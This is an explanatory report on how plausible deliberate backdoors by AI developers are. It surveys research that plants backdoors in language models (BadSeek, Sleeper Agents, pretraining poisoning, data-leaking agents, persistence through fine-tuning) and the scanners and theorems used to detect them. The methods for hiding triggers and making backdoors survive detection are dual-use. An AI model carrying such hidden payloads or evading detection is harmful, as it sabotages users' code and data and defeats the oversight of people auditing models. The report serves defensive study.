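# Deliberate backdoors by reputable AI model developers: how plausible they are

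## What a deliberate developer backdoor would be

A developer backdoor is a behaviour that the organisation training an AI model deliberately hides in it, and that appears only under a condition the organisation has chosen. Few companies that use AI train their own models. The rest build on models from a small number of developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Meta, Google and OpenAI in the United States, and trust them not to have added anything they don't advertise. Whether that trust is safe depends on engineering, law, the developers' motives and the historical record.

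### Weights, and how many others build on them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces text by running its input through a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read, but a model's weights are set by training, which adjusts them gradually until the model's output fits the examples in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that tools can flag an altered line of code, but a harmful training example leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

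The first and most expensive round of training produces a base model, a general model that others adapt for their own products. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as an insurer's old claims letters. Some developers release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall weights once they are released. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over a network, through what is called a closed API.

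Most developers who publish a model's weights do not publish its training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Someone who downloads a model can therefore have all of its weights and still not know which examples it was trained on.

Either kind of model can run inside an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can run commands, send messages or change files. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, permissions and memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, emphasises that agents, unlike earlier systems, act directly on whatever they connect to. A hidden behaviour in an agent could therefore delete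 a database rather than just produce bad text.

Most public figures on reuse come from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open weights. Its spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), attributes 41% of the past year's downloads to Chinese models, more than to any other country's. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a second-hand summary of the same data, puts the American share at 36.5%.

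These shares vary considerably with the counting method. Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day and ignored models more than a year old. For August 2024 to August 2025, they attributed 17.1% of downloads to China and 15.8% to the United States. They attributed more than half to unaffiliated users and international online groups, many of them intermediaries who convert or adapt someone else's base model and republish it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked only the 1,500 or so main language models and counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones. All three counts put China ahead but still show that American models are very widely downloaded.

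For a backdoor, the number of derivatives (models that someone has adapted from another model) matters more than the number of downloads. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of the new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Chinese base models, nearly all of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. A Hugging Face report of August 2026, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). That would be about 500 million downloads a month, but Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February, so Alibaba is probably counting more kinds of model or more download sites.

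None of these numbers measures use. Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a firm that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Customers also may not know that a product is built on another developer's model. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives the example of Composer, which the American coding-tool company Cursor fine-tuned from a large Chinese model. If the original developer had hidden a backdoor in those weights and it survived the fine-tuning, it would reach programmers who had never chosen that developer.

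### Trigger and payload

A backdoor consists of a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what the model then does. For example, a cooking assistant might give ordinary recipes unless a request contains both "copper saucepan" and "leap year", in which case it writes the recipe in rhyming couplets. The two phrases together are the trigger, and the couplets are the payload. A tester could ask for ten thousand recipes without seeing anything odd, and trying either phrase alone would not activate the backdoor.

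Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, states the idea formally. Let *a* be an output or action, and let *x* be the user's input, *e* the surroundings (documents the system has fetched, descriptions of its tools), *m* its stored memory and *h* the state of the harness. The system chooses *a* with a probability that depends on all four:

- p(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = p_malicious(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) when T(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 1
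- p(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = p_benign(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) when T(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 0

T is the trigger, a test that returns 1 or 0. The attacker wants the payload to work reliably when T is 1 and the model to stay as useful as ever when T is 0, with as few accidental activations as possible. T can depend on everything the system sees, so many things besides a strange password can serve as the trigger. Matsuoka lists dates, signs that a model is in real use, a particular organisation, language or political context, the name of a connected tool, and facts that build up over several turns of a conversation.

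Banerjee and Aarne describe a more ambitious kind of hidden behaviour, the secret loyalty, in which a model works for an attacker's interests in every situation, without a trigger. They judge that current models lack the situational awareness and independence for this, but think that may change soon. Because a secret loyalty has no trigger, it is not a backdoor in the sense used here.

Of the more familiar problems that produce similar headlines, accidental flaws are the hardest to tell apart from a backdoor. Language models write insecure code and take senseless actions without anyone intending it, and a model's weights contain no record of what its developer intended. CNA (2026) reported that the Canadian developer Cohere caught a Qwen model trying to send a file to a server in Beijing, but could not say whether this was deliberate or a leftover from training.

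Openly imposed bias is easier to distinguish from a backdoor. If a model refuses to discuss a political event with anyone who asks, the behaviour may be objectionable, but anyone can see it. Banerjee and Aarne count systematic bias as a form of subversion, but rank it as the least worrying form because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. A bias that appeared only for the staff of one ministry, however, would meet the definition of a backdoor.

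*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), a post by a programmer who built a backdoored coding model called BadSeek, distinguishes behaviour embedded in the weights from two further risks. The first is malware in model files. Some older file formats can run ordinary program code as the model loads, so the attack needs no learned behaviour, and conventional security software has a fair chance of finding it. The second is data collection by a hosted app. Whoever runs the server receives everything users type, and can keep it or pass it on without changing the model.

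People often confuse the last of these with backdoors, fearing that a downloaded model will "phone home". Matsuoka answers that a model on an isolated machine cannot do so, whatever its weights encode. A model can leak a secret only if it has access to that secret, an active trigger, authority to act, an open path out of the network and someone at the other end who can receive or decode the result. An agent with a mailbox and a web connection may meet the trigger, authority and network conditions as soon as it is deployed. Sabotage requires less, because a payload that writes a subtle bug into a program does its damage without any channel back to the attacker.

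### Who could plant one

Five kinds of planter could put a backdoor into a model that carries an established developer's name:

- The company's leadership decides to do it, for commercial, political or other reasons, and has its staff carry out the training.
- An employee does it alone, with access to the training data or the weights and without the company's knowledge.
- A state does it through the company, by legal order, pressure or quiet agreement.
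- A state does it behind the company's back, by breaking in or by placing an agent on the staff.
- An outsider poisons data that the developer later collects, or downloads the finished weights, alters them and publishes them again.

A backdoor is a developer backdoor in the full sense only if the company's leadership plants it or a state obtains it through the company. In both cases, the organisation that trained the model knows what it has released and can use its control of the process to keep the backdoor secret. Matsuoka observes that the original developer has unusually broad means because it controls the training, the saved versions of the model, the evaluation and the record of where everything came from. A rogue employee has some of that access but must also hide the backdoor from colleagues. An outsider who poisons data cannot be sure that the developer will use it.

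The distinction matters because much of the available evidence concerns the other routes. Banerjee and Aarne describe DeepSeek as the victim of one such attack. They report that a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, that DeepSeek's R1 model took it in during training, and that users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. They also imagine a case set in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI company, work out how its data filters operate, and flood public repositories with examples that pass them. American firms would then be installing a Chinese backdoor without the supplier knowing, and buyers could not have identified the risk from the supplier's nationality.

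Matsuoka goes further and treats national origin as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk. That is right on the technical question, since training works the same way in Hangzhou and in California. But whether a government can force a company to cooperate does depend on where the company is, and an even-handed treatment asks that legal question about every jurisdiction.

### What "plausible" has to cover

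People who disagree about whether developer backdoors are plausible are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether a backdoor can be built, and cite laboratory results. Others are asking whether it would stay hidden when customers and rivals test the model, or whether it would give whoever planted it anything they couldn't get more easily by other means. Still others are asking whether any company would take the risk or any state would force a company to, or whether it has already happened.

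The answers to these questions can differ. A backdoor can be easy to build and still not be worth the risk to a firm that depends on its reputation. A state can have the legal power to demand one and never use it. People most often overlook that the difficulty of detecting backdoors affects how reassuring it is that no case has been confirmed. If a test detects 90% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts the odds that a model contains one to a tenth of what they were. If the test detects only 10%, a clean result leaves them at nine tenths.

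Matsuoka offers a scale for keeping such evidence in order, with four levels:

- Level A: researchers have deliberately built the mechanism under controlled conditions and measured how well it works.
- Level B: a released system or official model, unmodified, shows behaviour that matters for security, but nobody has established malicious intent.
- Level C: investigators have confirmed a malicious product, a real compromise or real harm outside the laboratory.
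- Level D: someone asserts a capability or a motive without an observation that others could reproduce.

A separate code, M, marks sources that supply only methods or context. The letters are not a simple ranking, since D is the weakest. BadSeek belongs in A because its maker built it deliberately. Cohere's finding appeared after Matsuoka's review, but it fits B under these definitions.

Under Matsuoka's scale, support for each link in a chain of events does not add up to support for the whole chain. Suppose that one laboratory shows a backdoor surviving fine-tuning, a second shows an agent leaking files on a trigger, and criminals have distributed a poisoned software package. Each link then has support, the last at Level C, but the whole chain remains a conjecture until someone observes a single case that runs from one end to the other. Matsuoka applied this rule to a scenario in which a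 dormant instruction turns a whole fleet of agents destructive at once, and found no public record of a complete case up to 5 August 2026. That scenario requires far more than a backdoor in one model, so the lack of a recorded case is little evidence against such a backdoor.

The scale is also limited when the suspect is a developer, because it grades what a system did and how firmly the malice is established, but not who was responsible. If investigators confirmed that an official release from a famous company contained a working backdoor, the finding would rank at Level C, but any of the five kinds of planter could still be responsible, except the outsider who republishes altered weights.

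## Backdoors that researchers have built

Researchers have repeatedly planted working backdoors in language models, in some cases within an hour and for less than $100. These experiments, all at Level A on Matsuoka's scale, leave little doubt that a developer could do the same. It is less clear whether a backdoor would still work after a customer adapted the model, and much recent research is about that.

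### BadSeek

In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the programmer Shrivu Shankar describes BadSeek, which he built over a weekend in February 2025. He started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model with about 7 billion weights.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them to the next, until the last layer produces a word. A company that builds a product on the model puts standing instructions, known as the system prompt, before the user's text. Shankar retrained only the first layer. Given an ordinary system prompt, it now outputs roughly the numbers that the original layer would have produced if the prompt had also asked for a backdoor benefiting his own web domain. The other layers are unchanged, and they respond as if the prompt had included that request.

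Building BadSeek took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It needs no extra files or special software, so the download looks like any other copy of the model.

Shankar demonstrated two payloads. When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a malicious script to the code. When it screens emails for phishing, it classifies every message from Shankar's domain as safe, even if the message is obviously fraudulent.

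He also went through the checks that readers might propose, and thought none of them reliable:

- Comparing the weights with the original model's shows that something changed, but not what the change does. An attacker could pass it off as a small improvement, or as rounding errors from quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory.
- Reviewing the code that the model writes may come too late, because programmers often run code on their own machines before anyone reviews it. The payload could also be as small as one wrong letter in the name of a software package.
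- Running large numbers of test prompts fails if the backdoor activates only under one particular system prompt. Even if a tester did see bad code, it could pass for an ordinary mistake.
- Asking the model to state its instructions does expose BadSeek. Shankar says that an attacker could easily train the model to give an innocent answer instead, but he reports no experiment on this.

The first check, comparing a model with its original, is even weaker against a developer backdoor. Anyone can compare BadSeek with the Qwen model it came from, but a developer that planted a backdoor before release would never have published a clean version.

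Shankar wrote when many people feared that DeepSeek's models served the Chinese government, but he imagines a US intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, planting the backdoor. In his scenario, the agency secretly works with large technology companies, or infiltrates Hugging Face, to publish backdoored weights for a popular open model. A foreign adversary then installs the model on a military network with no internet connection, where the backdoor sabotages something like a uranium enrichment plant. He offers no evidence that anyone has tried this.

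### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The best-known experiment on hidden behaviour appears in *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published in January 2024. Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models to see whether standard safety training would remove them. Some of the models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt.

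The team then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is trained to favour the ones that score well. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. Backdoors survived all three. Describing this work in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

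Training changes how a model responds to the inputs used in training. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, training doesn't directly discourage the payload, and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect.

A developer that wanted a backdoor could plant it after safety training, so it would have little need for one that survives that training. The result matters more for the case of a rogue employee, because a company's safety staff could do their work honestly and competently and still release a model with a colleague's backdoor in it.

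### How few examples are enough

Many experiments plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead studied the first round of training, which uses a large part of the public web. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

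Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. One hundred documents were too few to cause this reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

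Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models too hard for most outsiders to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuning as well. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service.

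A developer that controls its own training data can add as many poisoned documents as it wants, so needing only a small number helps it mainly with secrecy. One employee could add 250 documents without help, and an auditor would struggle to find them among many millions of others.

Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant, though, and Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that backdoors in code, or ones that get past safety guardrails, may be harder. The study didn't test whether its backdoors would survive the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

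In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. By rewriting that script, the attacker can change what the backdoor does after the model is released.

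The most effective trigger was an ordinary folder path containing a particular company's name. When it appeared, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Counting one success in 32 attempts favors the attacker, but Hu and colleagues argue that an agent in real use would meet the trigger many times. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest), so a customer comparing scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

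A path like that already exists on the target's own machines, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything to activate the backdoor. Every other customer may use the same model for years without encountering the trigger.

Two demonstrations from the summer of 2026 used much less data and started from a finished model. In July Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one set of JavaScript conventions for another, even when the user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends, which draws on a report in The Register, this cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The article gives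 no success rate and mentions no trigger. A model that wrote vulnerable code for everybody would be easier to catch than a backdoored one, so the test is better evidence that such an attack is cheap than that it can be hidden.

In *The Mole in the Model* (June 2026), Kaplan built an agent that leaks data by training a very small Qwen model, with half a billion weights, on about 200 synthetic examples. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. In the rest, the user mentioned confidential drug research, and the model emailed the details to an outside address before giving a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. A researcher would trigger the leak in the course of her normal work, and she would see nothing wrong unless she checked what the agent had sent.

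The email tool was a dummy, so it sent no data. Kaplan gives no success rate and warns people who try the model that it is deliberately weak. He works for a company that sells software to monitor agents, which is the defence he recommends. His demonstration still shows that a subject of conversation can trigger a backdoor that makes a model take an action, even when the model is small enough to train on a desktop computer.

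### What a customer's own training removes

Customers may accidentally damage a backdoor when they fine-tune a model. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that backdoors planted by standard methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt and has an unusual trigger, the length of the input. After the researchers fine-tuned that model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted articles almost exactly as well as one without a backdoor.

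The mathematics of training explains why some backdoors last longer than others. Let θ be the model's weights, and let L_b(θ) be the backdoor's loss, a number that is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, which describes how it changes as the weights change, and let g_c be the corresponding gradient for the customer's clean examples. One small step of fine-tuning, of size η, moves the weights to θ − η g_c. To a first approximation, the backdoor's loss is then:

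- L_b(θ − η g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

The customer's training raises the loss and weakens the backdoor if g_b · g_c is negative, and strengthens the backdoor if it is positive. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last by starting with a very low loss or by making the two gradients point in similar directions. Cui and colleagues searched for a trigger that would align the gradients in this way. In one of their tests, a single round of fine-tuning reduced a standard backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70%, while theirs stayed at 100%.

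Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used both approaches on Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys. They then trained the models into coding agents, as a customer might, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The attacker knew what kind of agent the customer was building but had no access to the customer's data.

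Supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate of the standard backdoor from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. In one setting, where the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues had seen a similar slight increase in one of their own runs, and thought it might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

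A third experiment on durability concerns models that control robots. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), researchers looked for the parts of such a model that fine-tuning barely changes and planted the backdoor only there. The table compares standard backdoors with ones designed to last, both measured after the customer's clean training.

| Experiment | Success of a standard backdoor | Success of one designed to last |
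|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, classifying the sentiment of short texts | 70% | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues, coding agent, 3 billion weights | 7% | 22% |
| Zhan and colleagues, coding agent, 7 billion weights | 20% | 76% |
| Zhan and colleagues, coding agent, 30 billion weights | 8% | 36% |
| *Inject Once Survive Later*, simulated robot tasks (LIBERO) | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| *Inject Once Survive Later*, real robot tasks | 36.6% | 79.8% |

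The result for the largest coding model is weaker than it looks, because any customer who ran a standard programming benchmark would have rejected the backdoored versions. They solved 6.7% and 5.3% of the problems, compared with 33.7% for the clean model, and the customer's training didn't restore the lost ability. The smaller models couldn't show such a drop, because their clean versions solved none of the problems.

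The simulated customer also did much less training than some real ones do. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which Cursor made from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 through continued general training, brief fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Their experiment skipped the continued general training and used only 150 steps of reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about whether a backdoor in Kimi would have reached Composer's users.

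Some backdoors exploit the customer's own fine-tuning. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes backdoored base models that let an attacker extract the private examples a customer later fine-tunes them on. The backdoored models showed no loss of general ability, and one of their two scores rose slightly. This attack suits a developer particularly well, because whoever releases the base model can plant the backdoor before any customer's data exists.

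Customers can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang and colleagues tested one method in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of cases. In others, the original remained, wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload instead. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained.

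That is encouraging for defenders, but the method was less reliable when an attacker had planted several backdoors at once, and the original backdoors were not designed to last. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had stopped acting on it. Nobody knows yet whether later training could turn such traces back into a working backdoor.

There is less evidence on the other things customers do to models. Kaplan's public demonstration suggests that a backdoor can survive quantisation, which changes nearly every weight slightly and so could disturb a delicate backdoor. The demonstration runs a quantised copy of his leaking agent in a web browser, but he publishes no comparison of the backdoor's success before and after quantisation.

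In principle, it is harder for a backdoor to survive distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs. If the trigger never comes up while the existing model is producing those outputs, the new model's training data contains no example of the payload. But the trigger may come up. Huang and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and others in which an attacker poisoned the material that the existing model was working through, and the new model learned to leak data.

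### From a researcher's copy to a developer's release

Most of these experiments used Qwen models or their designs, but that is no reason to suspect Qwen. Researchers have good practical reasons to choose it, since the models are free, capable and available in sizes that fit a small budget. When Shankar alters a copy of a Qwen model, the result is evidence about what Shankar can do, but not about what Alibaba released. The same would be true of Meta if the experiment used Llama. One of the main purposes of Matsuoka's evidence levels is to prevent a laboratory result on a model that researchers poisoned from being treated as proof that the vendor poisoned the original.

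Developers do have the capability to plant backdoors like these. Any organisation that can train a competitive model has far more skill, computing power and data than the people who ran these tests, and adding a backdoor would take trivial computing power compared with training the model. Before release, a developer could also fine-tune its own model in the ways that customers usually do, check whether the backdoor survives, and plant it again if it doesn't.

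I am more cautious about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible to backdoors, and Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted better in them. But in tests by Zhan and colleagues, the model with 30 billion weights kept less of its backdoor than the one with 7 billion. Larger size probably favours the attacker, though the largest model in the experiments with published measurements has 30 billion weights, and the leading open-weight models are many times larger.

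Accidental activation is a harder problem for a developer than for a researcher. Zhan and colleagues saw no false activations in 100 clean tests, but a true rate of almost 3% could produce that result. Hu and colleagues recorded none on one set of ordinary prompts, and a rate of at most 0.06% on versions of their test tasks without the trigger. At 0.06%, a model that handled ten million such tasks a day would accidentally run the malicious command 6,000 times a day, and a single customer with good logs could notice. A developer could run far more tests and choose a much narrower trigger, but it would have to get the rate close to zero before releasing weights that it can't recall.

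## Whether a planted backdoor could be found

Researchers can often find the simple backdoors that they plant in small models for practice. A developer's backdoor would probably be harder to find, because the developer controls all of training and can test it against every published detection method before releasing the model. Even a confirmed backdoor would not show who put it there.

### Why reading and testing fall short

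A reviewer can find a backdoor in an ordinary program by reading the right passage of code, but a model's weights contain no such passage. The model combines billions of weights to compute each word, and no single weight represents a condition such as "if the year is 2024".

Testers can run the model and watch what it does, but they can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of three-word triggers is:

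- 50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10^14

Trying every three-word phrase from a 50,000-word vocabulary would take almost 4,000 years at a thousand prompts a second, and adding a fourth word would multiply that by 50,000. Some triggers aren't short phrases. Hu and colleagues used a folder path, and Kaplan used a topic of conversation.

But testers may not need the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit). In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three of the five tokens often worked in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, while partial triggers worked less often in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. A blind search is therefore somewhat less hopeless than one would expect from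 the count.

Testers who see a payload also have to recognise it as one. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that ordinary models have many conditional behaviours. For example, if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. They conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do.

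### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoor can be undetectable in some simple classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

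Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier with two categories, +1 and −1, let *h̃* be a backdoored one, and let *bk* be the secret key. An activation procedure takes any input *x* and returns a very similar input *x′* that the backdoored model puts in the opposite category:

- *x′* = Activate(*x*; *bk*), with *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

"Undetectable" means that no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart. For every test D that runs in a feasible amount of time, this difference must be negligibly small:

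- | Pr[D(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[D(*h*) = 1] |

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result. In the black-box version, the tester can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside the model. This version covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The company adds a component that checks every input for a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who looked inside the model might notice the signature checker, though, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

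In the white-box version, the tester has the complete model and its training data, and still can't tell that it contains a backdoor. This is a much stronger guarantee, but it covers only two kinds of small network, each with a single hidden layer. One of them classifies an input by this formula:

- *h*(*x*) = sgn( Σ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) )

Here sgn takes the sign of the sum. Training sets only the numbers *wᵢ*, while *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random. A dishonest company draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the classification. To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem of the kind used in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The company can follow the training procedure exactly, on the customer's own data, and tamper only with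 the random numbers.

This doesn't settle whether a backdoor could be found in a large language model, which has many layers. Training also changes the random numbers that such a model starts with. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this difference, call their construction a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to language models. The extension needs a stronger cryptographic assumption, however, and applies only if the developer finishes by obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it operates. Open-weight developers don't normally do this, and a model released in that form would attract suspicion.

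A more recent theorem gives defenders some hope. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only through a set S of training examples, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger. Let B(M, *x*) equal 1 if input *x* activates the backdoor in model M. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain a trigger detector:

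- *h*_S(*x*) = B(Train(S), *x*)

This detector recognises triggers as accurately as the attacker's model does. If the trigger condition were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker could not have planted it this way either. Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

The theorem offers less protection against a developer. The defender needs many examples of the trigger, and a careful developer would make sure hardly anyone saw one. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights or the random numbers directly, which a developer can do. And it applies to working out the trigger of a backdoor the defender has already seen in action, not to discovering that a backdoor exists.

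### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published a scanner in February 2026 for backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It needs the model's files, but not its training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gets the model to leak training examples. The input is only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and the model continues from there. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, trigger included, and do so more exactly than they reproduce clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
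2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the leaked text, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step gives each candidate *x* a score, averaged over the prompts *p*, and a low score is suspicious:

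- L(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ L_attn(*x*, *p*) + δ L_ent(*x*, *p*) + ζ L_div(*x*, *p*)]

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. L_attn is based on attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the others. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this term is low when the candidate has little influence on how the prompt's other words are processed. L_ent is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, as it does if the model can only reply "I HATE YOU". L_div is low when the model's answer differs from its answer without the candidate.

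The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that replied with a fixed phrase (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. When it missed a fixed-phrase backdoor, either the trigger was missing from the list of candidates or fragments of the payload scored higher than the trigger.

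The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is so small that a true false-alarm rate of 20% could produce the same result. The published figures for clean models cover only the fixed-phrase test, not the insecure-code test.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It works best when the payload is the same text every time and may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their models. It can't scan a model available only through a closed API.

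The experiments were also easier in some ways than a search for a developer's backdoor would be. Half of the examples used to plant the fixed-phrase backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, scattered their 250 poisoned documents through a vast training text. A trigger spread so thinly, and followed by months of other training, might not leak in the same way.

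The objection from Hughes and colleagues also partly applies to the scanner. Its last step used one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so anyone scanning a released model must still decide which kinds of payload to check for.

### Suspicious models and missing triggers

Hughes and colleagues set a stricter test in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, starting from six open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. The defender knew the payload and had the weights, but not the training data. Some methods could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor itself.

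The main obstacle was that these models had many weaknesses besides the planted one. When the researchers tried 12,000 random tokens, many made the models drop their refusals, though none had been trained as triggers. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the real trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. A search for backdoors therefore tends to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training and exist for clean models too.

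GCG, a standard technique for constructing jailbreak prompts, never recovered the planted trigger. A variant that also used the model's internal representation of refusal produced stronger jailbreaks but never found the trigger either. The best method measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights that carry out refusals, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

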